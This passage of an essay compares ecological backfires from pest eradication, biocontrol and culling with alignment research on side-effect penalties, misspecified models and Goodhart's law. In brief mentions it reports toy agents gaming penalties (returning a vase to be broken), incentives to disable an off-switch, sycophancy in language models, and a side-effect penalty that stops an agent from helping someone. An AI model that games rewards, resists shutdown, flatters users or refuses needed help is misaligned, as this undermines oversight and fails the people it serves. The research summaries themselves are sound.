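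*The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers every reported attempt before 2020 to permanently remove an invasive vertebrate from an island, a total of 1,550 attempts on 998 islands. Excluding attempts that were unfinished or undone by reinvasion, 1,081 of 1,227 succeeded (88%). The success rate was 82% on islands where people live.

These rates leave out 167 attempts after which the animals came back. The last column of the table counts those as failures.

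| Animals removed | Succeeded | Failed | Reinvaded | Success rate without reinvasions | Success rate with reinvasions as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 545 | 74 | 135 | 88% | 72% |
| Mice | 51 | 19 | 7 | 73% | 66% |
| Cats | 80 | 12 | 5 | 87% | 82% |
| Goats and other hoofed animals, except pigs | 150 | 13 | 4 | 92% | 90% |
| Stoats, weasels, mink and mongooses | 49 | 2 | 7 | 96% | 84% |
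| All animals | 1,081 | 146 | 167 | 88% | 78% |

The database is probably missing some failures, since Spatz and colleagues say that people under-report them. Case histories have the opposite bias. Even if only half of the failures reached the database, 79% of attempts overall would have succeeded, or 70% if reinvasions count as failures.

Success here means only that the target species is gone. Removing the cats from Macquarie Island would count as a success even though rabbit numbers then rose. The outcomes also don't show whether a failed attempt left more animals than before, so we can use these data to calculate how often attempts fail, but not how often they backfire.

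### Introducing natural enemies

In classical biological control, people import a natural enemy of a pest, usually from the pest's home region, and hope it will establish itself. Most of these agents fail. *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* cites failure rates of 74% for agents used against insects and other arthropods (1,764 of 2,384) and 62% for those used against weeds (277 of 449).

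The success rate is higher per pest than per agent, because managers often try several agents against the same pest. *Predicting natural enemy efficacy in biological control using ex-ante analyses* counts more than 2,000 agents released against about 400 invasive species, of which 283, or roughly 71%, were at least partially controlled. If each agent had an independent 26% chance of working, five tries would give a 78% chance of at least one success. The same paper counts only ten cases with negative outcomes, or about one for every 200 agents. But an insect that becomes established is usually permanent, so each extra try adds a small risk of lasting harm.

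Estimates of the harm to other species depend on how harm is defined. *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) used a worldwide catalogue of agents released against weeds and found that 60 of 457 (13%) had attacked other native or useful plants in the field. That count includes brief feeding by insects that had run out of the weed. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (Suckling and Sforza, 2014) examined how serious the damage was, and reports that more than 99% of 512 agents had no known significant effect on other plants. The worst damage was to a few cacti and thistles.

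Better testing before release may have reduced attacks on plants other than the target. Hinz and colleagues found that 18.2% of agents first released up to 1960 had attacked other plants, compared with 9.9% of those first released between 1991 and 2008. The decline could be due to chance (p = 0.061), and the newer agents have had less time to do visible harm. Biologists had tested a plant and wrongly judged it safe in only four cases. In 93.5% of the unpredicted attacks, nobody had tested the plant.

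*Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents* (van Lenteren and Bueno, 2026) reviews the record of biological control in Latin America and the Caribbean. One database lists 387 exotic species introduced there to control insect pests. Of these, 128 became established and 57 significantly reduced a pest. The database lists no harm to other species, but researchers seldom monitored such effects until about 50 years ago.

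Both exotic vertebrates in their wider survey, the cane toad and the Indian mongoose, helped to control pests but harmed other species. The mongoose reduced rats in sugar cane, but it also ate ground-nesting birds and carried rabies. The survey found reports of harm for only one of 114 exotic invertebrate predators, a ladybird, and for none of 338 exotic parasitoids, which are insects whose young develop on or inside a host and kill it. Toads and mongooses eat a wide range of animals, while parasitoids tend to be more selective, so the famous disasters are a poor guide to the risk from a typical biological control agent.

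### Killing predators

Records of predator control are much sparser. *Predator control should not be a shot in the dark* (Treves, Krofel and McManus, 2016) reviews controlled tests of ways to protect livestock in North America and Europe. It rejects 12 tests as flawed and accepts another 12, seven of which involved killing predators. Livestock losses fell in two of the seven, did not change in three and rose in two. None of the seven assigned the killing at random.

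With two backfires in seven tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 71%. One backfire comes from a comparison of two counties in the disputed study of cougar hunting in Washington State. The other comes from research on coyotes at a research station in California. The original researchers had analysed the coyote data in many ways, and Treves and colleagues used only the analyses that compared changes in losses over time.

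A later paper casts more doubt on the count. For *Robust inference and errors in studies of wildlife control* (2025), Treves and Khorozyan simulated losses before and after killing to see how often different study designs mislead. They included two common patterns, that people kill more predators where losses have been high and that the same places have high losses year after year, and also tried the reverse of each. Assuming half of all methods really work, and with both kinds of pattern present, between 8% and 88% of the effects found by non-randomised before-and-after comparisons were false. For randomised designs, the figure was about 4% to 10%. All seven tests of killing were non-randomised before-and-after comparisons.

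*Gold-standard experiments to deter predators from attacking farm animals* identifies only one reliable randomised trial of killing predators to protect farm animals, in which Australian researchers poisoned foxes. Treves and colleagues describe the protection for lambs as minimal and inconsistent. They recommend suspending lethal methods until better tests support them, but this mainly reflects a view about who should bear the burden of proof, since the evidence is too weak to show that killing generally fails.

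Larger reviews have not solved the problem. *Carnivore conservation needs evidence-based livestock protection* (Van Eeden, Eklund and colleagues, 2018) combined four reviews that had screened more than 27,000 studies and accepted 114. No study appeared in all four reviews, and few of the studies gave strong evidence. One review counted a method as backfiring only if losses rose by more than 10%, while another counted any increase. By the second rule, a method with no effect would appear to backfire about half the time.

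In *Killing sharks, wolves and other top predators won't solve conflicts*, Lennox, Gallagher and colleagues report that success was rare in the 141 studies they reviewed. They count a programme as successful only if it reduced the conflict without eliminating the predator. Most of the successes were in the Arctic, where people killed wolves to increase caribou or moose numbers. Lennox and colleagues suggest that responses to culling are easier to predict there because the food web has fewer links.

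### Culling against disease

*A systemic approach to assess the potential and risks of wildlife culling* (Miguel, Grosbois and colleagues, 2020) lists 14 culls, 13 against bovine tuberculosis and one against a contagious cancer in Tasmanian devils. The reported results were only beneficial for seven culls, mixed for four and only unfavourable for three. An unfavourable result does not always mean that the cull made the problem worse. For example, one of the three was a US programme that tested deer and killed the infected ones, at a cost of $38,000 per infected animal. The clearest increases in livestock disease were in the English badger trial.

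These 14 are examples, so they can't give a general rate. Miguel and colleagues also warn that many of the culls they reviewed had no comparison area and were judged by comparing infection before and after. They don't say how many had valid controls.

Newer reviews describe similar gaps in the evidence. *Knowledge mapping of risk mitigation measures against vector‐borne diseases* finds only limited evidence on culling and contradictory results for killing infected dogs to control leishmaniasis. According to *A Scoping Review of Foot‐and‐Mouth Disease in Wildlife*, the publications on controlling foot‐and‐mouth disease in wild animals are observational studies, contingency plans and outbreak reports.

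### Conditions for success

In 1995, Mary Bomford and Peter O'Brien argued that people can eradicate a vertebrate pest only if they stop immigration, remove animals faster than the population can replace them, and put every breeding animal at risk. The failures described so far suggest that success also depends on which animals a programme removes and how it deals with other species. Miguel and colleagues list 17 conditions that favour a disease cull. If a cull had an independent 90% chance of meeting each condition, it would meet all 17 about one time in six.

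**A closed population.** Miguel and colleagues cite a cull of deer mice in which newcomers replaced the whole population within two weeks, some from several kilometres away. This can't happen on a remote island, which probably explains much of the high success rate there. But the crabs at Seadrift and the bass in Little Moose Lake rebounded with few or no newcomers, because the survivors' young did so well.

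**Successful programs remove animals faster than the population replaces them.** To shrink a population that can multiply by λ in a year, managers have to remove more than 1 − 1/λ of it each year. Slovenia culled about a quarter of its wolves annually for 11 years, and Treves and colleagues report no effect on livestock losses. A population that can grow by a third each year would replace a cull of that size.

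Managers also need to know how many animals there are. In Dorset in 2015, the estimate of the badger population ranged from 879 to 1,547, and the licence required a cull of at least 615, which is 70% of the lower figure but only 40% of the higher one. New Zealand allows for such errors by reducing possums well below the density at which models predict bovine tuberculosis would die out. The disease has declined in cattle since 1994, though farmers also took measures against it in their herds.

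In successful eradications, every animal is exposed to the method. Suppose an island has 10,000 rats and each round of poisoning kills 99% of them at random. About 100 are left after one round and about one after two. If instead 1% of the rats live where no bait falls, those 100 survive however many times the team repeats the treatment.

Biologists on one peninsula tried to control a contagious cancer in Tasmanian devils by removing animals with visible tumours for two and a half years. The disease did not decline compared with an area without culling, even though it has no other known host and devils are easy to trap. Miguel and colleagues suggest that some devils were impossible to catch and kept the disease going, or that infected ones arrived from elsewhere.

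**Successful programmes remove the right animals.** The evidence for this comes mostly from programmes that removed the wrong ones. Hunters find older wild boar easier to kill, but many of these are immune to classical swine fever, so culling them can weaken the herd's protection. In a study of Eurasian lynx that Treves and colleagues reviewed, killing a male saved about 13 lambs and killing a female saved about two. But each lynx ranged over several flocks, so the average farmer saved less than one lamb per lynx killed.

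**Interacting species.** Doherty and Ritchie (2016), in *Stop Jumping the Gun*, describe fox poisoning that led to more cat activity and possum removal that led to more rats. Australia eliminated bovine tuberculosis from feral water buffalo by killing nearly all of them, and no other wild species there was spreading the disease. In France, where several species carried it, a cull covered deer, wild boar and badgers. Cattle herds there had no outbreaks until 2015, when the disease returned. Controlling all the known hosts may therefore help but not be enough. There is less evidence on the best order for removing species, but Macquarie Island shows the risk of removing a predator when control of its prey depends on a virus whose supply may run out.

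Researchers identified these conditions from results they already knew. A stricter test would be to score new programmes against them before the programmes begin, then check whether the scores predict the outcomes.

### Adaptive management

Managers often have to act before they know whether these conditions hold. In adaptive management, they run the intervention as an experiment so they can learn while acting.

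They begin with rival models that predict different results. For the earlier example of a 20% annual cull, the Ricker model predicts that the population will settle at 1,064 animals before each cull, and the Beverton–Holt model predicts 928.

Next comes a trial, ideally with several culled and unculled areas assigned at random. During it, managers monitor the outcome they care about and not the number of animals killed. Suppose they start by giving both models even odds, and their counts have a standard error of 100. A count of 1,050 favours the Ricker model by a factor of

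exp[((1,050 − 928)² − (1,050 − 1,064)²)/(2 × 100²)],

or about 2 to 1. It would take four independent counts like this to reach 19 to 1. A 60% cull would settle the question faster, because the models then predict 973 and 569, but it would also do more harm if both models were wrong.

Before the trial starts, managers also choose a stopping rule, which states what result would lead them to end or change the programme. The reactive badger cull, for example, ended early because of its interim results. The rule has to allow for delayed effects. Using a rule based on the first year alone, managers could have stopped proactive badger culling too soon, and they would have approved the spraying in the Volterra example.

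Finally, managers give more weight to the models that predicted well, use the new weights to choose the next action, and repeat the process.

Carl Walters, who helped to develop adaptive management, wrote in 2007 that most of the more than 100 attempts to use it in fisheries had never led to an experiment, and that the few exceptions had serious problems with monitoring. Martin Westgate, Gene Likens and David Lindenmayer reviewed the wider literature in 2013 and found 54 projects that claimed to practise adaptive management, of which only 13 had published monitoring data from the process.

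Some of those that continued have been useful. In an eight-year experiment in three New Zealand forests, John Innes and co-workers started and stopped pest control at different times. The kōkako, a threatened songbird, bred better when rats and possums were scarce, and its numbers grew. Since 1995 the United States has set duck-hunting rules using competing models of the mallard population. The models differ in how far better survival among the remaining ducks makes up for hunting deaths, and in how strongly crowding limits breeding. Each year officials use survey counts to update the weight they give each model. More than two decades of counts have favoured the models in which crowding has a weak effect, but have given less clear evidence on how far survival compensates for hunting.

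Treves and Khorozyan object that managers who revise their plans without randomised trials may learn the wrong lesson. In their simulations, simple correlations got the direction of an effect wrong about 8% of the time, compared with 2% or less for randomised designs. This is a good argument against adaptive management without controls, but not against the full method. Van Eeden and colleagues similarly say that where no proven method exists, managers should evaluate the one they choose while using it.

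### Functional eradication

Some populations are too widespread to remove completely. For these, the ecologist Stephanie Green recommends functional eradication, the strategy adopted at Seadrift, in which managers keep the species below a harmful level in the places that matter most. *Limiting invasive species may be a better goal than eliminating them* (Willis, 2021) reports that Green and Edwin Grosholz, who led the crab work at Seadrift, surveyed 232 managers and specialists in Canada and the United States. They argue that managers can protect more places with the money saved by not chasing the last animals.

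In a simple model, a population of N animals grows by rN(1 − N/K) a year, where K is the size at which growth stops. To hold the population steady, managers have to remove that many animals each year. If r = 0.5 and K = 1,000, they have to kill 125 a year to hold it at 500, but only 45 to hold it at 100.

Fewer kills do not mean less work, because scarce animals are harder to find. If trappers catch a share qE of the population, where E is their effort and q is how easy the animals are to catch, they need

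E = r(1 − N/K)/q.

Holding the population at 100 therefore takes 80% more effort than holding it at 500. If the survivors become wary, q falls and the effort rises further.

Functional eradication also depends on knowing how much damage a given number of animals does, and for some species there may be no safe level above zero. Suppression has to continue indefinitely, whereas a team that removes every animal can stop trapping and only has to watch for newcomers. If full removal costs as much as ten years of suppression, it pays for itself after ten years, provided the animals stay away. Complete removal is therefore more attractive on a remote island, where animals are less likely to return, than on open land.

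### The cost of doing nothing

Treves and Khorozyan conclude that inaction is better than hasty action based on non-randomised studies. This is reasonable when judging whether a cull has slightly reduced livestock losses, but less convincing for invasive predators on islands. Rats that have lived on an island for a century rarely vanish by themselves, so if they are gone after a poisoning campaign, we can attribute their disappearance to the campaign without comparing it with a control island.

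Inaction has also done the most harm on islands. *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates* reports that islands make up 5.3% of the world's land but have had 75% of known extinctions of birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles since 1500. Spatz and colleagues put the figure at 61%. Invasive species, especially cats and rats, are a major cause of these extinctions. If a seabird colony is in decline, doing nothing means fewer birds, and possibly none, so an eradication with a 70% chance of success may be well worth trying. In the Seychelles, teams cleared invasive vertebrates from more than 20 islands, and conservationists have since moved 20 native species to restored islands.

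Non-lethal methods are another option. Treves and colleagues accepted five tests of non-lethal protection for livestock. Guard dogs, lines of flags and similar methods reduced losses in four of them, and none showed an increase. In Europe, vaccine baits worked against rabies in foxes after culling had failed. But non-lethal methods can also do serious harm. In Botswana, fences meant to keep wild animals and their diseases away from cattle cut wildebeest off from water in dry years, and the Kalahari's wildebeest population fell from 315,000 to 16,000.

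## What alignment theory says about side effects and wrong models

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, has produced several methods for stopping an agent from doing harm while it pursues a target. Whether any of them would have prevented an ecological backfire depends on what went wrong, which was different in Hanoi and Seadrift.

### Sorting the cases by error

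The people in Hanoi who cut off rats' tails and let the rats go knew what would happen. They did well on the objective officials had set them, and knowing more about rats would only have made them better at it. The crab trappers at Seadrift had a sensible objective and would presumably have trapped differently if they had known how the population would respond. This suggests that an agent's objective was wrong if it would have done the same thing with full knowledge of the consequences, and that its model of the world was wrong if it would have acted differently.

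A model can have the wrong structure, as at Seadrift, but it can also have the wrong boundary or too short a time horizon.

| What was wrong | Case | What a simple plan leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Rat bounty in Hanoi | Whether the city has fewer rats |
| Objective | Fox bounty in Victoria | How many foxes remain |
| Structure of the model | Crabs at Seadrift | Adults eat the young |
| Structure of the model | Light culling of cats in Tasmania | Newcomers replace residents |
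| Structure of the model | Insecticide on Indonesian rice | The spray kills the pest's predators |
| Boundary of the model | Badger culls | Cattle TB on neighbouring land |
| Boundary of the model | Cane toads in Queensland | Native predators eat toads and die |
| Time horizon | Bass in Little Moose Lake | The fish evolve over two decades |
| Time horizon | Cats on Macquarie Island | The rabbit virus may run out |

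Some cases fit more than one row. At Little Moose, for example, young bass replaced the removed ones long before evolution could have had much effect.

Most of these errors are in the model, and a better objective would not have prevented them. Suppose an agent's model predicts that action a will lead to outcome f(a), and the agent picks the action with the highest U(f(a)), where U scores outcomes. Improving U, even until it matches exactly what people want, does not change f. A manager who uses the Beverton–Holt model for a population that follows the Ricker model expects a 20% annual cull to lower the count, but the count rises. Under any U that gives fewer pests a higher score, the manager will choose this cull if the expected reduction seems worth the cost.

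The objective does make some difference. If U includes the harm from being wrong, the agent has a reason to run a trial first, but only if it gives some weight to a model in which the cull could fail.

### Penalties for changing the world

The most developed proposals penalise an agent for its effects on the world, so that designers need not list everything it might damage. They date mainly from 2018 to 2020. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

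r − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Designers have to choose the baseline and the measure of deviation.

Using the starting state as the baseline, which is the obvious choice, makes the agent resist changes it did not cause, as *Concrete Problems* warned. In one of the team's toy worlds, an agent crosses a restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish of sushi towards a customer. With this baseline, the agent takes the sushi off the belt so that nobody can eat it.

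An inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, fixes that problem but creates another. In a second world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is intact. After collecting its reward, it therefore puts the vase back on the belt. By the same logic, an agent that had cleared the rats from an island would have an incentive to bring them back.

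The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward.

As their measure of deviation, Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already in x, lower if it would take a long time to get there, and 0 if it cannot get there. The penalty is therefore the average loss of access to possible states. Suppose the world consists of two vases, each intact or broken, which makes four states. If we ignore how long it takes to reach a state, breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both gives a penalty of 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent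 can return to the baseline, gives 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

Releasing the wolfsnail on Moorea made almost every state with wild tree snails unreachable, so an accurately calculated penalty for the release would have been large.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a list of goals. Their method is attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most future reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

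R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the reward for the task, λ is the weight of the penalty, and the division keeps the penalty from depending on the units of reward. The auxiliary goals can be random, because an action that greatly changes the agent's ability to pursue many arbitrary goals, such as wrecking a machine, probably also affects what the agent's designers want. The absolute value penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise the agent could avoid being switched off without penalty, since an agent that stays on can achieve more.

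Attainable utility preservation (AUP) with a stepwise baseline avoided the side effect in all five toy worlds, while an ordinary learner failed in three. In one world, five random goals were enough for AUP to avoid the side effect.

Comparing outcomes over a single step can miss delayed effects. In the world with an off-switch, an agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch at the next, so a single-step comparison gives disabling the switch a penalty of only 1. Comparing it with being shut down would give a penalty of about 250. Turner and colleagues solve this by using a model to simulate the consequences of acting and not acting over nine steps. They gave these planning agents perfect models, and Krakovna and colleagues also used a perfect model to calculate the baseline.

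### The same penalty with a wrong model

Suppose an agent has to reduce a population of 1,000 pests and receives a penalty equal to the change it causes, |N(act) − N(no act)|. Its model leaves out compensation, so it predicts that a 39.3% cull will leave 607 animals, which gives a penalty of 393. If the animals follow the Ricker model with r = 1.5, culling this share every year raises the count before each cull to 1,099, an increase of 99. The agent therefore predicts a decrease instead of an increase, and its penalty is about four times too large.

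The error grows when the agent looks further ahead. It predicts that five annual culls will leave 82 animals, for a penalty of 918, but the true count before the next cull is still 1,099.

Suppose the agent scores a plan by the reduction in pests minus λ times the penalty. With λ at 0.5, it expects a score of about 197 and goes ahead, but the true score is about −149. A λ above 1 would stop this cull, but no value of λ would let the agent distinguish it from one that really did remove 393 animals, so that cull would be stopped too.

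If the agent's model covers only the culled area, the side-effect penalty for anything outside that area is zero. A badger cull could raise cattle TB on neighbouring farms by 29%, the trial's original estimate, without adding to the penalty. Designers could include the neighbouring land in the model, but only if they thought of it, and the penalty was supposed to spare them from having to anticipate every side effect.

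Relative reachability and AUP are more sophisticated than a difference in head counts, but an agent that plans with a model still uses that model to predict every possible future, so errors in the model carry over into the penalty. Turner and colleagues also tested a version of AUP that learns from experience rather than planning with a model. It avoided the side effect in four of the five worlds, failing only where the effect was delayed. But it took 6,000 practice runs, the first 4,000 of them with random actions, and this would be impossible with real lagoons because each run would need a fresh one.

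### Defences that rely less on the model

Some defences use information from outside the agent's model. The four unculled bays near Seadrift gave an estimate of what would have happened without trapping, and this estimate did not depend on any theory of crabs. It was available only after the trapping, so this defence works best if the agent starts small.

A limit on the action, such as the number of sites or traps, is also easy to enforce without predicting anything. A limit on the predicted effect depends on the prediction, so it has the same weakness as the penalty. Preferring reversible steps takes some knowledge of the world, but much less than forecasting a population does. A manager can stop trapping at any time, whereas an introduced snail that breeds may be permanent.

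Using several models with different structures, as in adaptive management, also helps if one of them is roughly right. Where their predictions differ, the agent can at least tell that the outcome is uncertain.

Work from 2026 keeps the idea of a baseline but uses it in new ways. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, start from AUP and replace its auxiliary goals with the opinions of overseers, which can be weaker AI models. Each overseer i gives every proposed action a a score qᵢ(a). The penalty is the total difference from the scores for a cautious baseline action a₀:

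Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|.

After each decision, the system observes the harm ℓ, between 0 and 1, and changes the weight λ to λ + η(ℓ − α), where α is the rate of harm the user will accept and η sets the size of the adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious when the harm exceeds α and less cautious when it is below α. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm approaches α or less, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

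One test of this used 300 software repair problems, each with three candidate fixes, the most thorough of which often contained a deliberate security flaw. An unconstrained agent deployed a flawed fix 55% of the time and solved 29% of the problems. With α at 5%, it deployed a flawed fix 5% of the time and solved 14.3%. Always choosing the most cautious fix would have solved 12%, so the constraint removed most of the benefit of using the stronger agent.

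This partly solves the problem of the wrong model, because the weight depends on harm that has actually happened. But the proof requires every action other than the baseline to have a penalty above zero. If all the overseers overlook the same danger and score a cull the same as doing nothing, no weight will prevent the cull. The proof also assumes that the baseline action is harmless, which is doubtful on an island where rats are eating the last seabirds. Overman and Bayati add that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

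Time is another obstacle, because the bound on average harm exceeds α by an amount that shrinks only as the number of decisions grows. Suppose λ starts 10η below a safe level and harm becomes visible two decisions late. The bound then comes within five percentage points of α only after 260 decisions. A coding agent might make that many in a day, but someone who decides once a year whether to cull would need 260 years.

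Other recent papers also measure harm against a reference. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty from each action's outcome, based on the action's rate of harm relative to a reference action, which can come from an existing policy. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and a related method protect the agent's own options, and proposes a veto on actions that would harm the people in its care. This gap is real, because farmers near a badger cull could suffer even if the agent's options stayed the same. But a veto also needs a correct forecast of who will be harmed.

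Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use inaction as a standard for judging results. Their baseline value, V₀, is the value to people of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Their orthogonal value, V₁, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as a city whose bricks someone has rearranged at random. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

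V ≤ ηV₁ + (1 − η)V₀.

In the toy example, V₀ is about 7.8 and V₁ is 0, so with η at 0.5 any result up to 3.9 counts as a disaster. The definition separates a backfire, which is any result below V₀, from a disaster, which destroys much of what people have built up. It also credits improvements, which a side-effect penalty can discourage. V is the value under the world's true behaviour, averaged over what the designer is unsure of, so the agent's mistaken beliefs do not distort the standard. But the agent needs a model that predicts V to use this standard when choosing an action.

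### When the data confirm the wrong model

Economists have shown why an agent with a wrong model may not discover the error from experience. The agent's actions determine which data it gets, and the model that best fits those data may lead it to choose the same actions again.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define the situation precisely. The agent can believe only models from a certain set, each with its own parameters θ. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, and it believes whichever models in the set best fit the data that this strategy produces. The measure of fit for an action a is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

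Σ Q(y|a) · ln[Q(y|a)/Q_θ(y|a)],

summed over outcomes y. Q is the true probability of each outcome and Q_θ is the model's. The divergence is zero if the model is exactly right about that action. If it stays above zero for some action whatever the value of θ, the agent's set of models is misspecified. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of such learners settles down, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

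One of their examples is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Each performance is random, and nothing the instructor says affects it. A bad performance is usually followed by a better one and a good one by a worse one, because extreme results are rare. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, students improve by 0.8 on average after criticism and decline by 0.8 after praise. The instructor's model doesn't account for chance reversals, so the explanation that best fits the data is that criticism helps and praise harms. The instructor then starts to criticise some good performances too, and the data still seem to support doing so.

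Pest managers can make the same mistake. Suppose a pest population varies at random around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and managers cull after every above-average year. Even if culling does nothing, the next count will be about 160 lower on average. Managers who ignore chance variation will credit the cull with the difference, and they will not discover their error by collecting more years of data in the same way.

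A model can also forecast well and still lead to bad decisions. Boettiger (2022), in *The Forecast Trap*, simulated a manager who sets the yearly catch from a fish stock and has two models to choose from. The best policy keeps the stock near the size at which it grows fastest. Model 1 is accurate about that size but wrong about almost everything else. Model 2 forecasts much better, but following it leads to overfishing. A manager who began 99% sure of model 1 switched to model 2 after one round of updating, and was left with permanently fewer fish and smaller catches. Since model 2 had predicted this outcome, the manager had no reason to suspect it. With 42 candidate models, learning did less harm but still left the manager worse off.

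This is a problem for adaptive management, which gives more weight to models that predict well. Boettiger's main remedy is to use a wider range of models. Managers can also try actions that none of their models recommends, such as a lower quota, or choose policies that perform reasonably well under many models.

Abandoning models would probably be worse than using wrong ones. *Human judgment vs. theoretical models for the management of ecological resources* (2016) compared people managing a simulated fishery by intuition with mathematical models managing the same fishery. The models usually did better overall, but their worst results were worse than the people's when the fish had age classes that the models lacked. Even a model with the right structure could do worse than intuition if conditions varied a lot and past decisions had all been similar, because such data contain little information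 about the effects of other decisions.

An agent makes a related error when it relies on a correlation that its own actions will break. This is one form of Goodhart's law, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) traces to the observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* explains that in causal Goodhart, a measure is only indirectly linked to the goal, and intervening changes the link. This happened in Tasmania, where trap catches stopped being a good guide to cat numbers.

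*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) gives a simple example in which standard learning algorithms could make this mistake. An off-policy method, which can learn from decisions made under a different policy, learned to act on a misleading correlation, while an on-policy method, which learns from the results of its current behaviour, did not. Past records of wolf control could mislead an AI system in this way. But learning from its own actions would not guarantee that the system avoids the mistake, since Esponda and Pouzo's instructor learns that way and still makes it.

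The harm from such errors depends partly on how large they can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They prove that the strong form depends on the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, and that it is more likely when very large gaps are not too rare. A forecast is also a measure, so an agent that searches thousands of plans for the best forecast may choose the plan its model is most wrong about.

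*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies Berk–Nash ideas to language models. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, can be the best policy for an agent whose model of the world does not distinguish approval from accuracy. In the paper's theory, changing the rewards may only replace stable bad behaviour with cycles of good and bad behaviour. The paper reports that six families of models behaved as the theory predicts, and recommends shaping what an agent can believe as well as its rewards. Behaviour that fits the theory does not prove that the models hold such beliefs. The theory also assumes that the environment does not change, but the bass in Little Moose Lake did.

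### Objections to the analogy

Some of the human failures had human causes. Mao ignored biologists who warned about the sparrows, and Queensland released its toads despite Froggatt's warning. An AI system has no career to protect and need not ignore advice. This is a good reason not to treat the sparrow campaign as evidence about optimizers in general, though an AI system working for a government like Mao's could still receive a bad target. Career concerns and ignored advice do not explain the failures at Seadrift and Little Moose or in the reactive badger cull, where scientists ran the programmes, counted carefully and published results they had not wanted.

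A second objection is that a capable AI would know the ecology. It could read all the published research on overcompensation before setting a trap, and it would surely check whether cane toads can reach beetles in trees. Errors caused by not knowing the literature should therefore become rarer.

The errors that are harder to avoid come from not knowing the particular population. The Ricker and Beverton–Holt models can give the same predictions for it until culling begins, and an agent can't learn from reading which is right for a lagoon that nobody has studied. A capable agent could find out by experiment, for example by testing before the cull whether adult crabs eat the young, but it has to recognise that it needs to.

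This matters more at scale, because a thousand managers with different ideas will make different mistakes, whereas one AI system managing a thousand lagoons with the same model could make the same mistake in all of them. But it could also intervene in 50 lagoons chosen at random, leave another 50 alone for comparison, and learn more in two years than the managers would in decades.

The last objection is that if unpredictable consequences were a reason not to act, they would rule out almost everything. Staff at Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that studies wild animal welfare, make this point about their own field. Ending factory farming would change the use of land that grows 36% of the world's crop calories, with large and uncertain effects on wildlife, but few people think those effects are a reason to keep factory farms. The staff recommend monitoring, and steps that people can reverse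 or adjust as they learn more.

Doing nothing can also lead to harm, as on islands where rats threaten seabirds. But penalties with a stepwise inaction baseline always assign inaction a penalty of zero.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a penalty on side effects can keep an agent from helping someone. In its toy world, a person is trapped in a large vat that stands in the agent's way. An agent with no penalty smashed the vat as a shortcut, which freed the person in 98.7% of runs. With a penalty similar to AUP's, the agent walked around the vat and freed the person in only 0.3%. Adding a reward for improving the trapped person's situation raised the rate to 99.8%.

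## How AI systems manage simulated stocks, markets and real traps

The penalties and proofs in the last section mostly concern toy worlds. Researchers have also put AI agents in charge of simulated fisheries, markets and shared budgets, and some devices in the field now use AI to recognise animals. Many of the experiments test whether an agent stops when taking more would do harm, or whether agents sharing a resource cooperate. Few test whether an agent can discover that its model of the world is wrong, the ability that matters most for avoiding ecological backfires.

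### Learning to manage a simulated stock

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, used this method to set catches in a simulated fishery. Mathematicians already knew the best policy for such a fishery, which is to fish the stock down to a certain size and catch nothing when it is smaller. The agent had no access to the equations behind the simulation, but across 100 test runs it earned almost exactly as much as the best policy.

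The second example was an ecosystem close to a tipping point, beyond which it would collapse and be expensive to restore. A fixed rule that exactly offset each year's deterioration left the ecosystem so near the tipping point that random variation eventually pushed it over in most runs. The trained agent spent more at the start to move the ecosystem further from the tipping point, and by about the 200th step it had overtaken the fixed rule. It abandoned the ecosystem in only 3 of 100 runs.

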